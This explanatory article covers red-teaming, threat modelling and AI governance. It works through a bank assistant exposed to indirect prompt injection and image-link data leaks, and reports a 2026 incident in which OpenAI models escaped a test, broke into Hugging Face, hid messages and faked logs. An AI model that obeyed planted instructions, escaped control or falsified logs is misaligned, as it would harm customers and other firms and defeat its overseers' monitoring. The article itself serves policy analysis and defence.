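# Red-teaming and threat modelling in AI governance and risk assessment

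## What are red-teaming, threat modelling and AI governance frameworks?

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a system, plan or rule fail by thinking and acting as an adversary would. Threat modelling, which ideally comes first, means writing down who or what could cause harm, by which steps and with what access, and which safeguards stand in the way. Armed forces and computer-security teams developed both practices. AI companies and governments have since adopted them, mostly to test large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

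An AI governance framework is a law, standard or company policy that sets out what AI developers or users must do about risk. Many frameworks call for red-teaming of AI models. People can also red-team the framework itself by asking where a rule would fail if someone had a reason to get around it. It is harder to tell whether AI rules written without this exercise miss ways they could fail, or whether the exercise makes anything safer, especially when people use these terms loosely.

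### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union.

By the start of this century, red teaming had grown well beyond playing the enemy. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by a Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon, counted devil's advocates and independent outside advisers as red teams, along with stand-ins for an adversary. All of them deliberately challenged an organisation's own plans, programmes and assumptions. In one of the report's examples, which involved no mock attack, a committee that Donald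 Rumsfeld chaired in 1998 took the intelligence agencies' existing data on ballistic missiles, looked for other paths an adversary might take, and came to different conclusions about the threat.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes a red team, which challenges plans, ideas and assumptions, from a "red cell", which takes on the viewpoint of an adversary. Under these definitions, most of what AI companies call red-teaming is red-cell work.

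Computer security specialists also adopted the practice of playing the adversary. Majumdar and colleagues date the first such teams to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had people attack classified systems to find their weaknesses. Commercial "tiger teams" followed in the 1990s. Later teams added physical break-ins and deceptive emails to the technical attacks, so they tested a working organisation, including its staff and physical security. The penetration tests that some financial regulators now require of banks developed from this practice.

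Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, DEF CON, a hackers' conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Legal definitions of red-teaming vary, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a typical technical definition: structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

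Majumdar and colleagues object that this definition no longer covers plans and assumptions. They say red-teaming began as a way to question a project before anyone approved it, and that AI companies have narrowed it to a search for bad outputs from an existing model. They want red teams to start work when a product is first proposed, and to ask whether the problem needs AI at all, what new problems the product might create, and how an adversary could exploit it. Testers who arrive after the product is built can still ask whether the problem needs AI, but by then the company has already decided that it does.

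*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for the criticism that AI red teams focus on models and neglect the systems around them. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about the older practice of cybersecurity red-teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none described preparing for an engagement, scanning for weak points, or breaking in through ordinary software. The cybersecurity papers covered more of those stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.

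Published papers are a poor guide to what companies do in private, though, and at least one large team works differently. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team attacks whole products, including their databases and input filters. The team's members recommend that others do the same. So the focus has narrowed from systems to models in the literature, but only unevenly in practice. The narrowing from plans to products seems better supported, since none of the eight lessons Microsoft's team draws from its work is about whether to build a product in the first place.

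Sinha and colleagues want AI and cybersecurity teams to merge. They report that others favour specialisation, on the grounds that AI systems differ in kind from other software and that cybersecurity's structure would be wrong for a field changing as fast as AI red-teaming. They reply that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. This seems correct about attackers, but it doesn't address how to test for harms that involve no break-in, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to a person in distress.

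### Threat modelling

Most current threat modelling follows four questions, whose wording Adam Shostack, a security consultant formerly at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends nearly every word of the four questions. The first uses "working on" rather than "building" so that a team focuses on the part it is changing now and doesn't reopen everything it has ever built. "What can go wrong?" lets people answer without getting lost in an argument over what counts as a threat. "Do about it" is broader than "fix" because a team may mitigate, eliminate or accept a risk, or transfer it to someone else. The last question covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth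 the effort. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, changes it to "Did we do a good enough job?"

Shostack also warns that analysts who fear missing dangers that arise only when parts are combined tend to study larger and larger systems, and that their team can act on a shrinking share of what they find. This warning is relevant to the call for broader red-teaming.

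STRIDE helps with the second question by listing six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out this checklist for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. They also distinguished three terms that people often confuse. A threat is something undesirable that could happen, maliciously or not; a vulnerability is the feature of the system that makes it possible; an attack is what an intruder does to bring it about.

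An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for a faulty installation. These are alternatives ("OR"), so the cost of reaching the goal is the cost of the cheapest one. Some branches need several steps together ("AND"), so the costs of those steps add up. For example, to overhear the combination, the thief must listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud.

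Comparing the costs of different attacks shows how much a defence helps. In Schneier's made-up figures for opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If that person were paid enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief could hire thugs instead.

### A bank's customer assistant

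Suppose a bank wants to offer its customers an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can read a customer's account and send messages to the customer and to outside addresses, for example to forward a statement to an accountant.

*What are we working on?* The team draws a diagram of where text comes from and where it can go. The customer's questions and the account's transactions both go into the model. The diagram also reveals a source of text that is easy to overlook, the reference line that the sender writes on each incoming payment. A stranger can therefore get text into the model by transferring one penny to the account.

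*What can go wrong?* STRIDE gives the team a first list.

| Threat | Meaning | In the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A thief with a stolen password asks for the balance |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An outsider alters the address book that the assistant uses |
| Repudiation | Acting without leaving proof of who did it | With no log, nobody can show who ordered a message |
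| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | A customer's statement reaches a stranger |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | Planted text sets the assistant a long, pointless task before every answer |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A stranger's text takes effect with the customer's own access |

Only the last row is specific to language models. Vassilev and colleagues explain that these models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker who controls some of the data can insert an instruction, which is called indirect prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a case much like the bank's, in which a scammer emails someone whose assistant summarises their inbox and hides text in the email instructing the assistant to put a malicious link in the summary.

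Some failures happen without an attacker. For example, an AI assistant might confuse two accountants with the same surname and send a statement to the wrong one. Microsoft's red team therefore tests systems as ordinary users as well as attackers.

A small attack tree can rank the dangers by cost. In this example, which uses invented costs, a stranger wants to get hold of a customer's statement. Bribing a clerk costs £5,000. Stealing a password (£40) and getting past the second login check (£600) costs £640. Finding wording that the assistant obeys costs £50, and having the statement sent out then costs nothing because the bank has already provided the means to send it. This £50 route is the cheapest, and better passwords would not block it.

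*What are we going to do about it?* The bank could eliminate this route by removing the power to write to outside addresses, which raises the attacker's cost to £640. It could reduce the risk by filtering the reference lines, or by having one model read strangers' text and a second model, which never sees that text, send the messages. It could also insure against the loss, or accept it. Vassilev and colleagues note that no current defence stops every injection, and that designers may do better to assume some will succeed. This is a reason to remove the power to write to outside addresses rather than rely on filtering.

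*Did we do a good job?* The team can check that the drawing matches the product and that each threat has an owner, but somebody has to attack the filter to find out whether it works.

### Risk assessment and the three kinds of framework

A threat model lists what could happen. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely each harmful scenario is, how bad it would be, and whether that is acceptable. Estimating likelihood and severity requires evidence, but deciding what is acceptable is a choice. Vassilev and colleagues decline to set a tolerable level of risk because, they say, it depends on the use and the organisation. The bank has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

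Governance frameworks determine who makes that choice and under what constraints. A law binds everyone it covers, and a state can enforce it. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report certain serious incidents to the state. A standard is a description of good practice agreed by an expert or official body. It is usually voluntary, as NIST's guidance is, though a law or contract can make it binding by referring to it. A company policy binds the company's own staff, and the company can usually rewrite it. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which its red team uses to define categories of harm, is a company policy despite its name.

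### What a fault looks like in a model, a system and a rule

Red-teamers can attack an AI model, the organisation and system around it, or the rule that governs both. The faults they find, and who can repair them, depend on the target.

The typical fault in a model is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts images as well as text. It usually refused to produce illegal content when they asked in text, but often complied when they overlaid the instructions on an image. Whoever trains the model is responsible for fixing such faults.

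The same team found a different kind of fault in a service that used AI to process video. The service relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and an attacker could have reached the company's internal network by uploading a specially made file. The attack would have worked even if the model had been flawless. The engineers updated the tool and cut it off from the network. Faults at this level can also involve people. Majumdar and colleagues mention monitoring software that raises so many false alarms that its operators stop paying attention and may miss a real incident. Sinha and colleagues point out that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, and that careful controls can make up for unsafe parts.

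A policy can fail even when everyone follows it. Suppose the bank forbids the assistant to send messages to outside addresses, and the engineers comply. The assistant can still display images in its chat window. An attacker can plant an instruction that makes it show an image from a web address the attacker owns, with the customer's balance written into the address. The customer's browser then sends the balance to the attacker when it fetches the image. Vassilev and colleagues list this kind of leak among known attacks. The policy covered only messages, but it needed to cover every path by which data could leave.

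Testers who only send prompts to the model would see the leak and report a technical bug. To find the fault in the policy, someone has to read its text looking for ways to comply with it and still get the data out. This is called policy red-teaming, and it tests both the wording of a law, standard or company policy and its enforcement.

### How the methods fit together

The testers start with the reference line because the bank's threat model identifies it as the place to begin. Suppose they send 200 payments with planted instructions and the assistant obeys six, so the filter fails 3 per cent of the time. Before the test, the bank had rated this scenario as unlikely because of the filter. But each attempt costs an attacker only a penny. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The bank therefore has to revise its risk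 assessment quite drastically.

The framework determines what happens next. The bank's policy might require a named executive to switch off outside messages until the engineers have a fix, or a law might require a report to a regulator. If nobody has a duty to act, the finding may stay in a list of open tickets. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming without such follow-up performative. They want flaws in the model to prompt a fresh look at the wider system, and knowledge of the system to guide the next tests of the model. At the bank, switching off outside messages closes one branch of the attack tree and makes the image trick the easiest attack left, so the team has to go back to its second question.

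## Have AI rules missed failures that adversarial analysis would have caught?

The bank's policy failed because its writers considered messages but forgot images. That flaw was invented, though, and a flaw is easy to find when you planted it yourself. Two real frameworks give a better test. One is California's SB 53, under which the state required no report when AI models broke into another company's computers in summer 2026. The other is NIST AI 600-1, a voluntary US guide to the risks of generative AI. About 40 researchers used it in October 2024 to attack working products.

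A gap found after an accident shows that a rule's drafters needed adversarial analysis only if someone could have seen the gap beforehand and the drafters didn't leave it there on purpose. SB 53 fits the first condition well but the second poorly.

### What SB 53 counts as an incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the term by four alternatives:

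1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

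"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

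### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that August, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models escaped the test environment and, over several days in July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

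The weights category doesn't apply because the models were trying to get test answers, not weights, and the break-in caused no known death or injury. The lack of injuries also rules out the loss-of-control category, although OpenAI had certainly lost control of its models. The company would have had to report the same escape if it had injured someone.

The models' conduct fits the definition of harm from a catastrophic risk in two ways, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage would also have had to exceed $1 billion, and nothing suggests that it came close.

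Deception is the only category that requires neither an injury nor a billion dollars of damage, and the answer for it is much less clear. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI allowed METR, a research nonprofit, to investigate, and that METR found the models' agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring.

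KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described California's AI law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower. It applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

The remaining question is whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could argue that it did, because some 700 agents joined an attack on another company with no human directing them. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to get test answers, and that nothing in the episode made 50 deaths more likely. The statute provides no further test for deciding between these arguments. The company also makes the first judgement, because the state normally learns of an incident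 from the company's own report. Members of the public may also file reports, but only about incidents they know of.

California officials decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Snow was plainly right about three of the four reporting categories. The conclusion is open to dispute for the fourth, deception, and Snow reached it before METR published its report in late August. The California Assembly paper for the same hearing described the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception, the one category that might have applied.

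A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It is reasonable not to require a report for every stolen password, but the critics are complaining about an attack that a company's own models carried out. Such attacks are a much smaller class of event.

The missing report would have contained little. The statutory form covers the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The report would also have been exempt from California's public records law. OpenAI's public announcement in July was more informative.

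The gap matters more for incidents that companies don't disclose voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, reviewed its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. SB 53 didn't cover those cases either. OpenAI's disclosure was also limited, because the outside investigators agreed at its request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

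### Assessing a risk without reporting the event

SB 53 addresses models misbehaving inside the company that develops them. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

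Suppose a legislative analyst in September 2025 had expanded that one phrase about circumventing oversight into a threat model. The actor is a model in testing that has access to the company's research network. It leaves the test environment, breaks into another firm's computers and falsifies the logs. The company's engineers notice a week later. The safeguards are the test environment's isolation, the company's monitoring and the other firm's own security.

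The analyst then asks what the company has to tell the state at each step. Before the test, the company's framework must cover this kind of risk, and the state gets a summary of any assessment. The company doesn't have to report anything further when the model leaves the test environment, or when it breaks into the other firm, unless the intrusion injures someone or does catastrophic damage. The company may have to report the falsified logs if it concludes that they show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The engineers' discovery starts the 15-day reporting period only if the company has reached that conclusion. If the other firm is a hospital and a patient comes to harm, the company must certainly file a report.

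So the state regularly receives summaries of assessments of the risk of such an event, but it may never be told that one has happened, and the summaries are a poor substitute for a report of the event itself. SB 53 partly closes this gap by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that kept describing its internal risks as negligible after an escape would risk breaking the law.

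A reader can do this walk-through without technical knowledge of how a model might escape, using only the text of the bill and the threat-modelling habit of following one scenario from start to finish. The two duties look complementary when read clause by clause, as people usually read bills.

### The amendments that OpenAI asked for

In late August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Under the proposal, described in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout model development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

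Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, presented this as a reversal by a company that had once fought the law. OpenAI's earlier position on SB 53 is somewhat less clear. Its leaders did oppose SB 1047, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente con Hugging* notes that the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom, which asked for state rules to match federal and international ones, didn't name SB 53.

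The analyst's scenario also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's wording. OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, but the quoted request does not change the definition of a critical safety incident. A company that caught one of its models breaking into another firm would still have to report the event only if that definition covered it. The request is also worded in terms of confidential information, so it might not cover a model that wiped another company's files without reading them. Legislators could fix both faults in drafting if they noticed them.

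None of OpenAI's proposals had become law by early December 2026. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the legislature's session ended on 31 August, which left about ten days to act. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including widening the reportable incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That change would address the gap more directly than OpenAI's request does.

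*California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that lawmakers at an oversight hearing in late October promised a package of bills for the next session. The state published its recommendations on 18 November, and *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as proposals for legislation. So for at least four months after the break-in, a company in OpenAI's position would have faced the same definition.

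### The NIST exercise

NIST published NIST AI 600-1 in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The guide sorts the risks of generative AI into categories, but some people who tried to use it reportedly couldn't understand parts of it.

In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company, had about 40 researchers red-team AI products for two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, lists the targets as Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The researchers were to use the NIST guide to judge how well these products resisted misuse, such as spreading disinformation, leaking private data or fostering unhealthy emotional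 bonds with users. They found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. For instance, Llama shared information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in certain languages other than English.

Some of the guide's risk categories proved too vague to be useful in practice. The 139 methods have attracted most of the attention, but they reveal faults in products and have little bearing on whether the guide was any good. Without the number of attempts, or some grading of how serious each success was, they don't even show how weak the products were.

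This kind of vagueness can make a rule fail. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely user that it looks forward to their talks. One tester might record this as an unhealthy emotional bond and another as good manners. If they can't use the guide to settle the disagreement, a company can pass the test by picking the reading that suits it, and a regulator who wrote the category into law would have trouble enforcing it.

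Even narrow rules can be hard to apply. In a separate pilot, NIST (2025) had testers talk to three applications, which dealt with television spoilers, recipes and travel directions. The applications were supposed to follow simple rules, such as not giving away the plot of a series, and annotators judged whether they had broken them. Although NIST had a written definition of a violation, 111 of the 741 answers before calibration, or 15 per cent, were "unable to determine". Broader harms are presumably harder to judge.

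NIST never published the report on the October exercise. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In July 2025 the administration's AI action plan called for this sort of red-teaming. It also ordered a revision of NIST's framework, but the aim was to remove terms such as "misinformation" rather than to make the categories usable.

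The exercise is decent evidence that people who use a framework on real products find faults that its drafters left in. It's weaker evidence for adversarial analysis, because forty ordinary testers filling in forms might have found the same vague categories. The report is unpublished, so outsiders can't check which categories failed or whether the researchers agreed about them. The exercise took place about three months after NIST published the guide, too late to help with the drafting.

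### Hindsight

Gaps in a rule are easy to see after an accident. If nobody could reasonably have thought of an event like the Hugging Face break-in in 2025, it is unfair to blame the drafters of SB 53 for leaving it out, and a red team would have missed it too.

The best evidence on this question is the history of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), written for a July hearing, sets out an earlier and wider definition of a critical safety incident. Amendments on 5 September narrowed the definition.

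| Category | July 2025 draft | Law as signed | Would the break-in have required a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft or alteration of, weights | Always counted | Counts only if death or injury results | No under either text |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | No under either text |
| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or injury | Probably under the draft; no under the law |
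| Deceiving the developer | Counted unless a test was designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably under the draft; arguable under the law |

California's July draft, which existed ten months before the break-in, would very likely have required OpenAI to report it. Either loss of control or deception would have been enough, and each probably applied. Loss of control would have counted if Hugging Face's losses amounted to damage to its rights in money or property, and deception would have counted if METR is right about the logs.

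Critics also objected at the time. On 30 September 2025, the day after Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press reported that a late change had limited reports about hacked weights to cases of injury or death. Alexandra Tsalidis, a researcher at the existential-risk think tank Future of Life Institute, told the paper that the theft of weights should alarm the authorities because it comes before the injuries and could be a sign of lost control. New York's legislature had passed a bill that covered events showing an increased risk of serious harm, even if no harm had followed.

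So the general failure, in which a dangerous event injures no one and therefore goes unreported, was visible in 2025. But nobody seems to have described the particular case, in which models under test break into another company, and asked who would have to report it. Tsalidis was talking about stolen weights. It's also unclear how high a red team would have ranked this gap. A team that predicted forty gaps, only one of which occurred, would deserve less credit than the story of SB 53 suggests. To test the method properly, someone would have to write down the predicted failures of a new law before it takes effect and count, some years later, how many occurred.

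### Deliberate choice and political compromise

The history that answers the charge of hindsight creates a bigger problem for the claim that adversarial analysis would have caught the gap. If the wider definition was there in July and gone by September, the drafters created the gap by removing it, rather than overlooking it.

Members could read about the narrowing of SB 53 before they voted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns", one of which limited some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. In the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explains that the bill had come back because of substantial amendments since July. At the hearing in August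 2026, Bauer-Kahan said it had been "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's reporting thresholds when the bill passed.

A high threshold can be sensible. An office that gets a report every time a model behaves oddly in a test will soon stop reading the reports, and companies bear the cost of writing them. Newsom's office also told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which makes a narrow start easier to defend. On this view, the unreported break-in is a residual risk that California knowingly accepted.

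That account is too generous in one respect. The committee's September analysis, which records the narrowing, also described the reporting system as a way to identify potential harms and mitigate them "before escalating into catastrophes". A system that mostly takes effect after death or injury can't do much of that. The committee also wrote that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and it described tests in which models had evaded human oversight. The analysis therefore contained all the elements of the Hugging Face scenario, but nobody had put them together. The staff may have lacked the time, since the amendments had appeared only the week before.

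The narrowing also fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Catastrophes are rare, so most of that evidence has to come from events that fall short of catastrophe. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

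The drafters seem to have narrowed it mostly because of SB 1047. Newsom had vetoed that bill after fierce opposition from industry, and Wiener told KQED that the work with the governor on the new one was meant to produce a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign". Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. When the Public Press asked who had made which edits and why, Wiener's staff said they couldn't answer. The same negotiations narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, as the Public Press reported in *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

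Wiener now says that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He may be right, but he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, is more careful in the same Mission Local article. He says that with SB 1047 in force, the state could have begun to set up mandatory audits and require companies to take measures against loss of control. That might have made the break-in less likely, which is a different benefit from receiving a report afterwards.

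Political bargaining explains the gap better than ignorance does, and adversarial analysis doesn't secure votes or a governor's signature. Researchers had already red-teamed the text of SB 1047 in 2024, and the governor still vetoed it. So the strong claim that SB 53 failed because nobody red-teamed its text beforehand is probably wrong.

Adversarial analysis could still have made the effect of the change clearer to legislators. The committee's list described it as limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm, which was abstract enough to sound like a minor edit. From a one-page scenario, they would have learned that the state might have no right to be told if a company's models broke into another company. Wiener might still have had to give way. But reports under SB 53 were already confidential, so he could have offered the industry a compromise that asked little of it, such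 as a private notice of any escape, with no penalty attached.

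## How can a law or policy itself be red-teamed?

Policy red-teaming applies the method of the SB 53 walk-through to any law, standard or company policy. A team lists what people who would gain from the rule's faults could do.

A red team's findings depend heavily on who it treats as the adversary. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) casts companies in that role and looks for ways they could get around the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (Chilson, 2024) instead looks for ways enforcers could abuse SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53.

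### The procedure

Neither work sets out a complete procedure, but together with later experiments they suggest one with six steps:

1. State the rule's purpose in a sentence or two. Otherwise nobody can tell a loophole from an exception that the drafters wanted.
2. List the people the rule affects and what each of them wants. Auditors, competitors and enforcement officials belong on the list as well as the regulated companies.
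3. Search for conduct that satisfies the text and defeats the purpose.
4. Check that the conduct would pay, after counting legal risk and lost business.
5. Propose a repair.
6. Attack the repair as though it were a new rule.

Definitions, thresholds and exemptions are good places to start, because they determine who has a duty. A company looks for the cheapest change that would free it from the duty, while an official asks how broadly they can interpret a word such as "reasonable".

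The sixth step is needed because a repair often forbids a trick as described without removing the reason it worked. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, where they trained a language model to maximise its score under simulated regulations and added a clause after each successful exploit. On five of the regulations, they continued training for 100 rounds, and loopholes were still accumulating at the end. Under the drug patent and credit card rules, later strategies complied with the wording of the new clauses but still used the original trick.

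### Getting round the EU AI Act

Avoision is conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The word joins "avoidance", which is lawful, to "evasion", which isn't. Yew and colleagues include a strategy only if it meets three criteria:

- It complies with the letter of the Act.
- It nevertheless runs against the Act's intent.
- It is economically rational, for instance because it costs less than compliance.

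They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and models, while fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue. So a company has a reason to escape the duties without openly breaking the law. They sort the ways of doing this into three tiers by how much of the Act a company would escape.

Strategies aimed at the Act's *scope* would free a company from it altogether. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and designed to work with some autonomy. A recruitment firm could therefore have a clerk approve each of its model's rankings, then argue that the software only gives advice, a tactic Yew and colleagues call a human veneer. People tend to rely too much on AI advice, so job applicants would face much the same risk as before. As a precedent, Yew and colleagues describe how, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops,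 seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead, and got similar seeds that the rules didn't cover.

A company can also stay within the Act's scope but claim one of its *exemptions*. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research and development, and this exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could label a project as research, publish nothing useful, and ignore it when the resulting data or models gradually ended up in its products. There is a precedent in whaling, where Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption in the international rules.

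In the last tier, *categories*, a company accepts that the Act applies but tries to be classified in a group with lighter duties. The Act treats education as a high-risk use, so a system built for schools carries heavy obligations. A developer could instead market much the same product as a general-purpose model with many uses, including in schools. Chrysler similarly designed a small car in 2001 to count as a light truck, because US environmental rules were less strict for trucks.

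Yew and colleagues recommend repairs for each tier. For scope, they want EU lawmakers to state that the law still covers systems wrapped in human or conventional software layers. For exemptions, they want technical standards to specify what a developer must release to qualify for the open-source exemption. For categories, they suggest replacing companies' own risk assessments with independent ones, and setting standards for choosing benchmarks and counting the computation used in training.

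The taxonomy is a good guide to where to look, but some of its entries are weaker than others. The human veneer may fail under the Act's wording, because the definition of an AI system lists "recommendations" among its outputs. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that courts have yet to interpret the Act, and that there was little documented avoision of it when they wrote. Their precedents also include failures, such as Google's attempt to escape an Illinois privacy law by arguing that the conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss that case.

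Legal risk also makes the third criterion harder to meet than it looks. If a strategy saves €400,000 and losing in court would bring a €35 million fine, the strategy pays only if the chance of losing is below about 1.1 per cent. A smaller fine, or savings across many products, would raise that threshold, but a company would still want a fairly safe legal argument.

### When the official is the adversary

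Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist formerly at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, starts with the incentives of the people who enforce a law. Prosecutors build careers on big cases against well-known defendants. They can win without persuading a judge, because companies often settle to avoid the cost of litigation even when they think the law is on their side.

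SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", write a safety protocol, and file statements that they had complied. Chilson tested a late version of the bill against two scenarios.

In the first, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of computers in California from starting. A subcontractor had checked the code with a tool built partly on a large developer's AI model, but the tool missed the error. The damage comes to $400 million, and one person suffers severe kidney damage when a home dialysis machine fails. An ambitious prosecutor has three possible targets and picks the model's developer, which is the richest and best known.

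The prosecutor begins with the developer's filings, looking for any missed step. If they are in order, two obstacles remain. The bill set a threshold of $500 million for one kind of critical harm, but it also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", and the accident's $400 million in harm is arguably comparable. The prosecutor must also show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and offers the accident itself as the main evidence.

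In the second scenario, which doesn't require an accident, an official who wants to stop AI development receives a developer's safety protocol, investigates whether it is adequate, demands more information, and perhaps asks a court to halt the work in the meantime. The same official could issue guidance that releasing open-source models is incompatible with reasonable safeguards, or use binding audit rules to restore requirements that legislators had deleted.

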